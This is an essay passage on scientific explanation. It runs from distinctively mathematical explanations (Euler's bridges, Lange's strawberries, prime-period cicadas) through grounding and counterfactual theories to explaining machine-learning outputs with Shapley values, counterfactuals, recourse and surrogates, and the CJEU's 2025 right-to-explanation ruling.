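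A mechanist can answer that the gas law does not explain why heating a gas makes it expand, so we must go down at least one level. But every part has parts of its own. Channels open because parts of a protein move, and these move because of forces between atoms. Siegel and Craver leave open whether constitutive explanations must continue down to fundamental physics, and whether something like proportionality could determine where to stop. Proportionality might allow a neuroscientist explaining the impulse to stop at the channels, because any molecule that opened and closed in the same way would have produced the same impulse. But by the same reasoning she could stop one level higher, at Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, because any membrane that let ions through in the same pattern would have produced the same impulse.

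## Can something be explained without citing causes?

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations leave out the molecules, but they still describe what causes a nerve impulse. Scientists often use mathematics to describe causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of explaining why Halley's comet has a period of 75 years. Some philosophers think that in other cases the mathematics itself explains the event. If they are right, some explanations of events do not work by citing causes.

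### The bridges of Königsberg

When the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler took up the problem in 1735, the Prussian city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four land masses. One land mass had five bridges and the others had three each. Nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Euler's explanation, in outline, is this:

1. Whenever walkers pass through a land mass, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave.
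2. So a land mass where the walk neither starts nor ends must have an even number of bridges.
3. A walk has one start and one end, so at most two land masses can have an odd number of bridges.
4. In Königsberg all four did, so no such walk was possible.

Euler explained why no one had managed to walk across each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, and his explanation does not depend on how people walked or what the bridges were made of. If a gunman had shot everyone who tried, the shootings would also have explained the failures, but that explanation would have cited a cause.

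### Twenty-three strawberries

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives a simpler example. A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Lange accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure. With 24 she would have succeeded, so the number passes both Lewis's test for a cause and Woodward's. But he argues that it does not explain her failure *by* being a cause. It explains the failure by helping to make success mathematically impossible. She would still have failed if the laws of nature had been different, so the failure was more necessary than any causal law could make it. Lange calls such explanations *distinctively mathematical*. Roughly, each fact they rely on must be either

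- more necessary than ordinary causal laws, as mathematical truths are, or
- part of the task or arrangement that the question takes for granted, such as that the bridges stay where they are.

These conditions exclude some bad explanations, such as the claim that a planet moves in an ellipse because its distances from two fixed points always add up to the same total, and any curve with that property is an ellipse. The premise about the distances is not especially necessary, nor is it part of what we mean by a planet's orbit.

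Lange allows a few laws of nature into these explanations. Hang one pendulum from the bob of another, and let both swing in the same vertical plane. Two angles fix the position of this double pendulum, and each angle returns to its starting point after a full circle, so the possible positions form the surface of a doughnut. We can picture the pendulum's potential energy as the height of a landscape on this surface. The pendulum can rest wherever the landscape is level, that is, at its low points, peaks and saddles. For a smooth landscape on a doughnut, the numbers of these points satisfy

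$$N_{\text{low}} - N_{\text{saddle}} + N_{\text{peak}} = 0.$$

There must be at least one low point and one peak, so there are at least two saddles and at least four positions of rest.

This argument relies on Newton's second law, which implies that the pendulum can rest only where the forces on each bob cancel. Lange thinks this law is more necessary than the laws about particular forces, because it would still have held if gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance. He adds that the argument explains why two different double pendulums, one of them driven by springs, both have at least four positions of rest. Calculating the forces on each pendulum separately would make this look like a coincidence.

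### Why cicadas count in primes

Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground only every 13 or 17 years. In 2005 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that biologists need number theory to explain why these periods are prime numbers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* notes how widely philosophers have discussed his example. According to one hypothesis, prime periods help cicadas avoid predators that also appear in cycles. If a predator and the cicadas appear in the same year, they next meet after the lowest common multiple of their periods:

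| Predator's cycle | Meets 16-year cicadas every | Meets 17-year cicadas every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| 3 years | 48 years | 51 years |
| 4 years | 16 years | 68 years |
| 5 years | 80 years | 85 years |

The 17-year cicadas do better in every row because 17 has no factor in common with any of the predators' periods.

Lange regards this as an ordinary causal explanation of why cicadas have prime periods, because it describes how natural selection favoured them. He thinks the explanation becomes distinctively mathematical only if we narrow the explanandum to the fact that cicadas with prime periods tend to suffer less from such predators. He says the same about honeycombs. In 1999 Thomas Hales proved that hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall. This theorem explains why no other pattern of equal cells would use less wax,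 but to explain why bees build hexagons we must add that saving wax helped them survive and reproduce.

### Explanations that run backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account also admits explanations that run the wrong way. For example:

- Mary does not have 23 strawberries, because she shared her strawberries equally among her three children, and 23 is not divisible by 3.
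- Either none or two of a city's land masses have an odd number of bridges, because Marta crossed each bridge exactly once.

Each argument is as valid as the original and uses the same mathematics, but it gives evidence for its conclusion without explaining it. Hempel's model had the same problem with the flagpole, since it counted an argument of this kind as an explanation. Craver and Povich argue that mathematics has no direction of its own, so the direction of these explanations must come from facts about the world. Mary's pile explains her children's shares because the shares come from the pile.

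Lange replied in 2018 that the reversed arguments fail his second condition. The layout of the bridges is part of the task that the walkers fail to perform, whereas equal sharing is not part of the question of why Mary does not have 23 strawberries. But Craver and Povich had already pointed out that we can rephrase the questions. For example, we can ask why the knot Terry untied in his shoelace was not a trefoil, a kind that nobody can undo without cutting. This question takes the untying for granted, but the untying does not explain why the knot was of another kind. In *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Povich argues that Lange's reply is unsatisfactory because it leaves too obscure what it means to be "constitutive" of a task. Lange seems to need more than a fact about what the questioner takes for granted, since we can rephrase a question to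 take almost anything for granted.

### A mathematical fact in disguise?

Rephrasing a question also makes it easy to produce mathematical explanations. Suppose we ask why a flagpole's shadow has a certain length, *given* the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the way light travels. We then need only trigonometry to answer. Lange roughly agrees, but says that the explanandum has changed, because we are now explaining why the shadow has that length *if* those conditions hold.

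Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, argue that all of Lange's examples either depend on hidden causal facts or explain something that is hardly a physical fact at all. One example is that at any moment two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. Let $T(x)$ be the temperature at longitude $x$, and let

$$f(x) = T(x) - T(x + 180^\circ).$$

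Let $f$ be the temperature at a point on the equator minus the temperature at the opposite point. Halfway round the equator, $f$ has the same size but the opposite sign. If temperature varies continuously, $f$ must be zero somewhere in between, and there the temperatures at the two opposite points are equal.

But temperature can jump where two materials meet, such as water and vapour. Whether it varies continuously depends on physical processes, so Jha and colleagues conclude that the supposed mathematical necessity comes from a contingent causal fact. They also point out that some double pendulums have fewer than four positions of rest, because their energy landscapes do not meet the theorem's conditions. They argue that if we write the necessary conditions into the question, we are left explaining a piece of mathematics with some physical details added. We could do the same with the electric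 field around a charged wire, though Lange considers the explanation of that field an ordinary causal one.

In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) replies that none of these objections succeeds. He denies that his account turns every causal explanation involving mathematics into a distinctively mathematical one. He also denies that the explanations it covers are too common or insubstantial to teach philosophers anything.

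The point about temperature corrects one of Lange's examples, but he has always allowed contingent conditions, and even Jha and colleagues treat the fixed position of the bridges as background. Their worry about changing the question is harder to answer. The claim "Nobody can cross each bridge once if four land masses have an odd number of bridges" is hardly more than Euler's theorem, whereas a particular walker's failure one afternoon is an event that depended on how people had built the city. Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, suggests that if we distinguish more finely between the things being explained, causal and mathematical explanations complement each other.

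### One fact in virtue of another

When the air in a room warms up, the average kinetic energy of its molecules rises. For an ideal gas, the average energy of the molecules' movement from place to place is

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,kT,$$

where $k$ is a constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. The rise in energy does not cause the rise in temperature, because that is what the rise in temperature consists in. Philosophers say that one fact *grounds* another when the second holds in virtue of the first.

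Grounding also occurs in logic. "It is raining or snowing" may be true because it is raining, but as *On the nature of reasons* (2024) observes, it sounds wrong to say that the rain *causes* the sentence to be true. Unlike a mathematical equation, grounding has a direction. The rain makes the sentence true, not the other way around.

Lewis dealt with Walt's immunity to smallpox by denying that it was an event. He cannot give that answer here, because a change in temperature is an event. He could say instead that the warming and the rise in energy are one event described in two ways. But if describing an event in terms of molecules can explain it, that explanation does not cite the event's causes.

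### Dependence without intervention

In *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Non-Causal Explanations?*, Reutlinger (2015) argues that causal and non-causal explanations work in the same way. Both show how the fact being explained would have been different if the facts that explain it had been different. For example, if Königsberg had lost any one of its seven bridges, only two land masses would have had an odd number of bridges, and a walk crossing each remaining bridge exactly once would have been possible.

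Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi make a similar point about the strawberries in *Explanatory abstractions* (2016). We learn both that the mother had to fail and what her failure depended on. She could have succeeded with two fewer strawberries or one more, and we can see this without imagining a different arithmetic.

Woodward had already allowed for non-causal explanations of this kind in *Making Things Happen*. One candidate is that the stability of the planets' orbits depends on space having three dimensions. In a space with $n$ dimensions, Newtonian gravity would weaken as $1/r^{\,n-1}$, so with four dimensions it would follow an inverse-cube law. The physicist Paul Ehrenfest showed in 1917 that under such a law the planets would eventually have hit the sun or escaped from it. We can therefore say what would have happened with four dimensions, although it is hard to make sense of an intervention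 that adds one.

But counterfactuals can also run backwards. If Mary had shared her strawberries equally, she would not have had 23. We can exclude the reversed explanation by asking what would happen if someone intervened to change the number of strawberries, but then the explanation is causal by Woodward's own standard. The same problem arises with the bridges, so in both cases the theory either allows reversed explanations or relies on causation to rule them out. The number of dimensions is a better candidate for a non-causal explanation because it seems that no one could intervene to change it.

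Grounding raises another problem for the counterfactual theory. If it is raining *and* snowing, "It is raining or snowing" would still be true without the rain, although the rain helps to make it true. In *Metaphysical explanations and the counterfactual theory of explanation*, Roski says that the theory seems unable to cover grounding explanations. Reutlinger argues that it does cover them in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?* Lewis's theory of causation had the same problem when either of two causes would have been enough, so Reutlinger may be able to use some of the solutions philosophers have devised for causes, such as holding other facts fixed.

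### Skow: reasons why reasons are reasons

In *Reasons Why* (2016), Bradford Skow argues that every reason why an event occurred is either a cause or a ground of it. He accounts for mathematical explanations by distinguishing these reasons from the reasons why they are reasons.

Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, illustrates the distinction with a story in which Jill throws a rock at a window, but Joan catches it. The window stayed intact because Joan put out her mitt. Joan's action mattered only because Jill had thrown the rock, but Jill's throw is not a reason why the window stayed intact. Similarly, the layout of the bridges caused the walkers to fail and is the reason why they failed. Euler's theorem is a reason why the layout is a reason, but not a reason why they failed.

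The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why there are equal numbers of men and women. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who tend to have children of that sex will have more grandchildren, so the numbers become equal again. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought that this was not a causal explanation, because it works whatever the earlier numbers were. The philosopher Bradford Skow replies that the explanation does have a cause, which is that the population was never all male or all female, and that Fisher's reasoning shows why this fact explains the present numbers.

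People mention Euler's theorem when someone asks why the walkers failed, and Skow has to explain why this helps if the theorem is not part of the answer. He points out that a good response can go beyond the question. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, the reply "He's sick" answers the question she would have asked next.

Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, objects that an answer to a why question can include the reason why something is a reason. If someone asks how you rescued a swimmer, you might answer that you jumped in, swam five metres, grabbed her and brought her ashore. "I swam five metres" is part of that answer, even though it would not answer the question by itself. Lawler adds that the mother's failure also depends on the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3, so a complete answer can include that fact.

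If Lawler is right, an explanation of an event can include something that is neither a cause nor a ground, even if Skow has correctly identified the reasons why the event occurred. Lange goes further by denying that the layout explains the walkers' failure as a cause. Skow holds that causes explain *because* they are causes, even when a theorem connects them with their effects. In *Reasons Why*, a review of Skow's book, Pincock (2017) notes that Skow gives no direct argument for this stronger claim.

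Skow's theory does exclude the reversed explanations, because Marta's walk neither causes nor grounds the layout of the bridges. But the theory covers only events. As Pincock remarks, scientists also ask why general facts hold, such as why all whales are mammals. Another such fact is that a double pendulum has at least four positions of rest, and the theory leaves open whether mathematics explains it.

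### Explaining while the cause is unknown

Newton thought his law of gravity explained the tides even though he did not know what caused gravity. Leibniz would not accept an explanation that left out the cause. Jansson (2014) argues in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* that causal theories cannot make sense of Newton's position. If explaining means citing causes, someone who is unsure of the causes should be equally unsure whether he has explained anything. Newton's position would then be conceptually confused, but Jansson finds it sensible.

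Woodward could reply that Newton did know a cause, because he knew that the tides would be different if the moon had a different mass, even if he did not know how the moon acted on the sea. Jansson answers that the law alone does not show that the moon's mass is a cause in Woodward's sense. An intervention on the moon's mass must affect the tides only through the mass, and without some view of how gravity works, we cannot tell whether such an intervention is possible. Newton thought that gravity's cause acts in proportion to mass, but it does not follow that mass is the cause. Jansson claims only that her reading of Newton is reasonable, and a causal theorist may doubt that Newton was so undecided about causes.

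A causal theorist could also simply accept that laws sometimes explain without causes. Jansson argues that this would bring back the problem of the flagpole. If the earth moves in a circle of radius $r$ and takes a time $t$ to go round the sun, the sun's mass is

$$M = \frac{4\pi^2 r^3}{G\,t^2} \approx 2 \times 10^{30} \text{ kilograms}.$$

Newton's laws let us calculate the sun's mass from the earth's orbit, but the calculation does not explain why the sun has that mass. Causal theorists say this is because the earth's orbit does not cause the sun's mass. But if laws can explain without causes, the lack of a causal link shows only that the calculation is not a *causal* explanation.

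According to *The Problem of Extra Mathematical Explanation*, philosophers of science broadly agree that explanations rest on objective, one-way relations of dependence. Jansson, in *Explanatory asymmetries*, looks for such a relation in laws, starting from the conditions under which they apply. To vindicate Newton's explanation of the earth's orbit, the relation would have to run from the sun's mass to the orbit and not back, even for someone with no view about what causes the orbit.

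## What do explanations of a machine-learning output say about causes?

A computer could learn to estimate the sun's mass from the planets' orbits. The orbits would explain why the computer gave a certain figure, because different orbits would have led to a different figure. But they would not explain why the sun has that mass. Someone who asks for an explanation of such an output may want to know why the computer produced it, or why the world is as the output describes. Many disputes about explaining machine learning arise because people mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

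A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to many examples. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and savings as inputs, or *features*, and output a loan decision. Someone who asks why the model turned an applicant down is asking what led to the decision, not for evidence that it was right. The true answer may be that the model relied on something irrelevant to whether she would repay.

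Hempel's account seems to let us explain any output of a model by deducing it from the model's settings and the input. Schuster and Boge (2025) discuss this argument in *How can we trust opaque systems?* but doubt that a model's settings amount to a law. Even if the settings do amount to a law, a large model has too many of them for anyone to follow the deduction. Researchers have therefore looked for shorter explanations.

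### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use small causal models to show how the two questions come apart. They measure a feature's effect on an outcome $Y$ in the world by asking how much the average value of $Y$ would change if someone raised the feature from one standard deviation below its own average to one standard deviation above it. They compare this effect with a standard measure of how much the feature contributes to a model's predictions of $Y$:

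| Relation of the feature to the outcome | Does it help the model predict the outcome? | Would changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome directly | Yes | Yes |
| It causes the outcome only through another feature | Hardly | Yes |
| It shares a cause with the outcome, and the model has that cause as an input | No | No |
| The outcome causes it | Yes | No |
| The outcome and another feature both cause it | Yes | No |

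A remote cause adds little to a model's predictions when a feature between that cause and the outcome already carries the information. Salmon's screening-off rule excluded remote causes for the same reason. An effect of the outcome can be an excellent predictor, as skid marks are of a car's speed, even though changing the effect would not change the outcome.

Flaxman and colleagues also trained a system to estimate the effects of interventions from data alone. They generated artificial datasets from eleven families of causal models, for which they could work out the true effects. On new datasets from the same families, the correlation between the system's estimates and the true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and was lowest where there were hidden common causes. But different causal models can produce the same data, as with the barometer and the storm. When they do, such a system can at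 best average their effects, giving more weight to the models that were more common in its training, so its causal assumptions come from the examples its designers chose.

### Sharing out the credit

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games with several players. Let $v(S)$ be the output we would expect if we had only the inputs in the set $S$. If there are $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

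$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\bigr].$$

An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that input changes the expected output, over all the orders in which we could add the inputs. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

To use the formula, we have to decide what it means for an input to be missing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed why this choice matters with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. We want to explain why the output is 1 when both inputs are 1.

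The *conditional* version of $v$ is the output we expect after *seeing* some of the inputs. If we see that $x_2$ is 1, we can infer that $x_1$ is 1 too. The *interventional* version is the output we expect after *setting* some inputs and drawing the others from their usual distribution, so we cannot infer anything about $x_1$ from setting $x_2$ to 1.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
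| No inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to $x_1$** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Credit to $x_2$** | **0.25** | **0** |

For example, the conditional version assigns $x_2$ a credit of 0.25, even though the model never uses it. This is the average of $1 - 0.5$, the change when we add $x_2$ first, and $1 - 1$, the change when we add it second.

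Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional version is right. They treat the inputs as causes of the output, but stress that this claim is only about the computer. In the world, the thing the model predicts may cause the features. We don't need to know anything about the world to work out what the model would output if someone typed in a different value for $x_1$.

### Where the dispute stands

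The interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 1$, and a model fitted to real cases may give erratic outputs for them. The conditional version avoids such combinations but requires another model of how the features are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both difficulties and a disagreement about "indirect influence". Suppose that in a segregated town $x_1$ is an applicant's district and $x_2$ is her ethnicity. The model never uses her ethnicity, but a regulator may still want an explanation to show how closely the model's decisions follow ethnicity.

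Researchers often describe the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) does. The most common software uses the interventional version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which they ask researchers to state. The two versions of $v$ generally agree only if the features are independent of one another, which real features seldom are.

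Some critics object to the standard definition itself. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) cites proofs that the definition can give no credit to features that are critical to an output and some credit to features that don't influence the output. The paper recommends against using the definition. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes the problem to the choice of $v$ and proposes a replacement.

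An explanation that is true to the data may still not be true to the causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that setting a feature should also change any other features it affects in the world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and each gets a credit of 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets 0. The model is the same in both cases, so we cannot determine from its behaviour which credits are right.

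### Does a big breakfast prevent diabetes?

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which attribution seems to yield an absurd medical discovery. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether he has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and $U$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15 per cent whatever the patient ate.

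Suppose the reading is 135. If $C$ was 60, we would expect a reading of about 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of diabetes of about 66 per cent. If $C$ was 100, we would expect about 125 and 165, and the probability is about 0.3 per cent, because the large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Large breakfasts therefore get negative Shapley values, as if they protected against the disease.

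Martin and Haufe change the formula to use interventions on the other features instead of observations of them. A glucose level that someone has set carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so the credit for breakfast falls to zero. This method requires a causal diagram, because the data alone do not show that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose.

Their correction gives the right answer about what causes diabetes, but it would be misleading as an account of a model that diagnoses diabetes from $G$ and $C$. The size of the breakfast changes such a model's output, as it should. The original values are misleading only if someone takes them to be about the patient's health.

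### The nearest world with a loan

A rejected loan applicant may know how much each input contributed to the decision and still not know what would have changed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her what change would have led to approval. In their example, the bank says that it refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have made the loan if she had earned £45,000.

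To find such statements, they look for the smallest change to the input $x$ that gives a desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises a changed input $x'$ whose output differs from $y'$, and the computer increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

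$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its median. This formula favours changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to understand.

Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a closest possible world from Lewis, but their worlds are lists of numbers rather than complete histories. They say their method is closer to Pearl's interventions, because it changes some variables and holds the others constant. It also needs no knowledge of causes in the world. They compare a model's output to a belief that someone would not hold if some fact were different. If a man trusts Capricorns more than other people, a Capricorn's birthday explains why he trusts her, but it does not make her trustworthy.

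The nearest world depends on how we measure distance. In one test, a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. It predicted a slightly above-average grade for one student, and a computer searched for the nearest input that would have made the prediction average. Two measures of distance gave different answers, both true of the same network. With the first, the student's earlier grade average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score barely changed. With the second, which allowed for how much each feature varies, the grade average fell only to 3.0 and the exam score dropped from 39 to 34.

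For black students, some of the nearest changes included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a nearest change that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, because other changes nearly as small may include a change of race.

The smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's output may be too slight for anyone to see. Engineers call such changes adversarial perturbations and use them to fool image classifiers. "If these pixels had been very slightly different, the computer would have labelled the dog an ostrich" could be a true counterfactual, but it would not help most people understand why the computer recognised the dog.

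### Getting the loan

Someone who hears that a higher income would have secured a loan may set out to earn more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn that the nearest counterfactual can be bad advice. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} \geq 225{,}000.$$

An applicant with an income of \$75,000 and savings of \$25,000 scores 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. If only her income changed, she would need to earn \$100,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of any extra income. Each extra dollar then adds $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ to her score, and she needs only another \$10,000. With an income of \$85,000 and savings of \$28,000, her score is

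$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000.$$

Both figures are right. The higher one applies when someone changes the income typed into the computer but leaves the savings as they were, and the lower one applies when someone changes the applicant's actual income and lets her savings follow.

In other cases, the changes named in the nearest counterfactual are not enough. A farming team might learn that a rice paddy would have had a better predicted yield on higher ground, other things being equal. But a paddy 100 metres higher may be about 1°C colder, so the move might not improve the prediction at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a nearest counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features affect none of the others. They propose finding the smallest *intervention* that would change the output. This can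 be done exactly only if the equations for how the features affect one another are known and there are no hidden common causes. A bank is unlikely to have such equations for its customers.

Even perfect advice about how to get the loan may not make the applicant a better borrower. She could borrow \$5,000 from her brother, leave it in her account for a week and apply again. Her savings would then be \$30,000, which would raise her score to 225,000, but she would be no better able to repay. Cartwright made a similar point about teachers who hoped to live longer by buying insurance.

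### Choosing what to mention

A bank that explains a decision to an applicant by saying "because your income was \$75,000" leaves out other causes, such as the applicant's savings, the bank's formula and the electricity that powered its computer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things and argued that researchers in explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions. He concluded that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes instead of all of them. They also tend to find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they are given a cause behind them. Displaying every step that led to a computer's output identifies causes without yet explaining the output to an ordinary user.

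In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of small animals by their features:

| Animal | Legs | Eyes | Wings | Stinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 | No |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 | No |

If someone asks why the program called an animal a spider rather than a beetle, it can answer that the animal has eight legs, not six. The number of legs does not explain why it called another animal a bee rather than a fly, since both have six, so the program would have to mention the wings or the stinger. Lipton's account of contrastive explanation gives these results, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) observes that the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues are contrastive in the same way. But spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings. Lipton had no rule for choosing among several relevant differences, and a computer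 needs one. Users often leave the contrast unstated, so the program may also have to guess it, perhaps from what is normal.

Halpern's definition of explanation offers a more exact way to choose, based on what the listener considers possible. If the applicant does not know what figures the bank used, her income alone does not explain the refusal to her, because someone with the same income and savings of \$30,000 would have got the loan. Her savings alone do not explain it either, because an income of \$100,000 would have been enough. Income and savings together explain it. If she already knows that the bank recorded her savings as \$25,000, her income alone explains the refusal. In 2024 Hana Chockler and Halpern applied the definition to programs that classify images, including those that report an absence, such as "no tumour". The philosopher Sander Beckers argued in 2022 that explanations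 of a model's outputs should guide action. He distinguished explanations that identify what is sufficient for an output from those that identify what would change it.

These definitions work well inside a computer, where the function linking inputs to outputs is known and anyone with access to it can test an intervention by running it again. There is no such advantage when the question is about the applicant's finances or the patient's health.

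### Can a simplified model explain the original?

Miller suggested that a system may need a second, simpler model of its own decisions, used only to explain them. A model that approximates another in this way is called a *surrogate*. Many surrogates approximate the original only near the case being explained, often by fitting a straight line to its outputs there.

The result can depend on what counts as "near". For example, we might want to explain the output of the one-input model $x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$. A line fitted to inputs very close to 0 has a slope of $-3$, which suggests that raising the input lowers the output, but a line fitted to evenly spread inputs between $-3$ and 3 has a slope of $+2.4$, which suggests that raising the input raises it. Wachter and colleagues criticized local surrogates for this dependence on the range, and doubted that ordinary people could learn to allow for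 it. Woodward would say that each line is invariant over a limited range at best, so anyone who uses it to explain the output has to know that range.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised the more general objection that every useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched a complicated model perfectly would be that model. She concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand without a surrogate.

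The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that scientists routinely explain things with false models. Physicists treat gas molecules as points and planets as perfect spheres, and these idealisations still give us understanding. Andrés Páez had argued in 2019 that researchers should aim at users' understanding, which does not require a surrogate to be true in every detail. Juan Durán is more sceptical, holding that much of what this field calls explanation is only classification. Emily Sullivan accepts that idealisation can be legitimate but argued in 2024 that leading methods, including feature attribution and counterfactuals, do not yet meet the standards scientists apply to their own idealisations.

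Strevens's view of idealisation suggests one such standard: a falsehood is harmless if it concerns something that made no difference. Treating a planet as a perfect sphere passes, because the planet's bumps hardly affect its orbit. A surrogate can fail even if it predicts every real output correctly. For Janzing's model $f = x_1$, the surrogate $g = x_2$ does so because the two inputs are always equal in real cases. But it is wrong about what the output depends on, since changing $x_1$ alone changes $f$ and not $g$. Fleisher's comparison therefore justifies only those surrogates that also respond to interventions roughly as the original model does.

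There is usually no independent way to check whether an explanation of a complex model is correct, so Schuster and Boge propose looking for agreement instead. They ask first that a single method give consistent explanations in related cases, and then that different methods agree in comparable contexts. So far, different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5. But two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The conditional and interventional credits for $f = x_1$, for example, differ because they measure different things.

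### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 reviews, participants saw a case and a model's score, with or without an explanation of the score, judged whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence.

Odds ratios for four of the versions are below. A value of 1 means that the odds of being right, or of reporting greater confidence, were the same with an explanation as without one.

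| How the method fills in missing inputs | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| From cases with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| From the data as a whole (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may lead people to rely too much on the model. Standard technical tests of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. The accuracy figures are imprecise, though. The highest was 1.19, with a margin of error that runs from a moderate loss of accuracy to a fairly large gain.

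The lack of improvement is less surprising given what the explanations covered. The participants had to judge a fact about the world, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. The charts showed which inputs had raised or lowered the model's score, which helps only someone who can use that information to tell whether the model is wrong in this case.

### What a rejected customer can ask for

A mobile-phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). EU data-protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the law contained no binding right to an explanation.

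In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), decided in February, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision had been taken. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling, as quoted by the German website datenschutz notizen, requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", so handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court said that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which allows counterfactual explanations without requiring them. A comment by the Swiss website CDBF calls such information a good method and refers to the proposal by Wachter and colleagues.

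Suppose the firm tells the customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for two more years. She can check whether the firm has the right date for her move and challenge the decision if it does not. She may also want to argue that moving house has nothing to do with paying a phone bill. She needs evidence about people who move house to support that argument, because the firm's statement, though true, is only about its model.

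## Can tracing a neural network's internal causes explain what it does?

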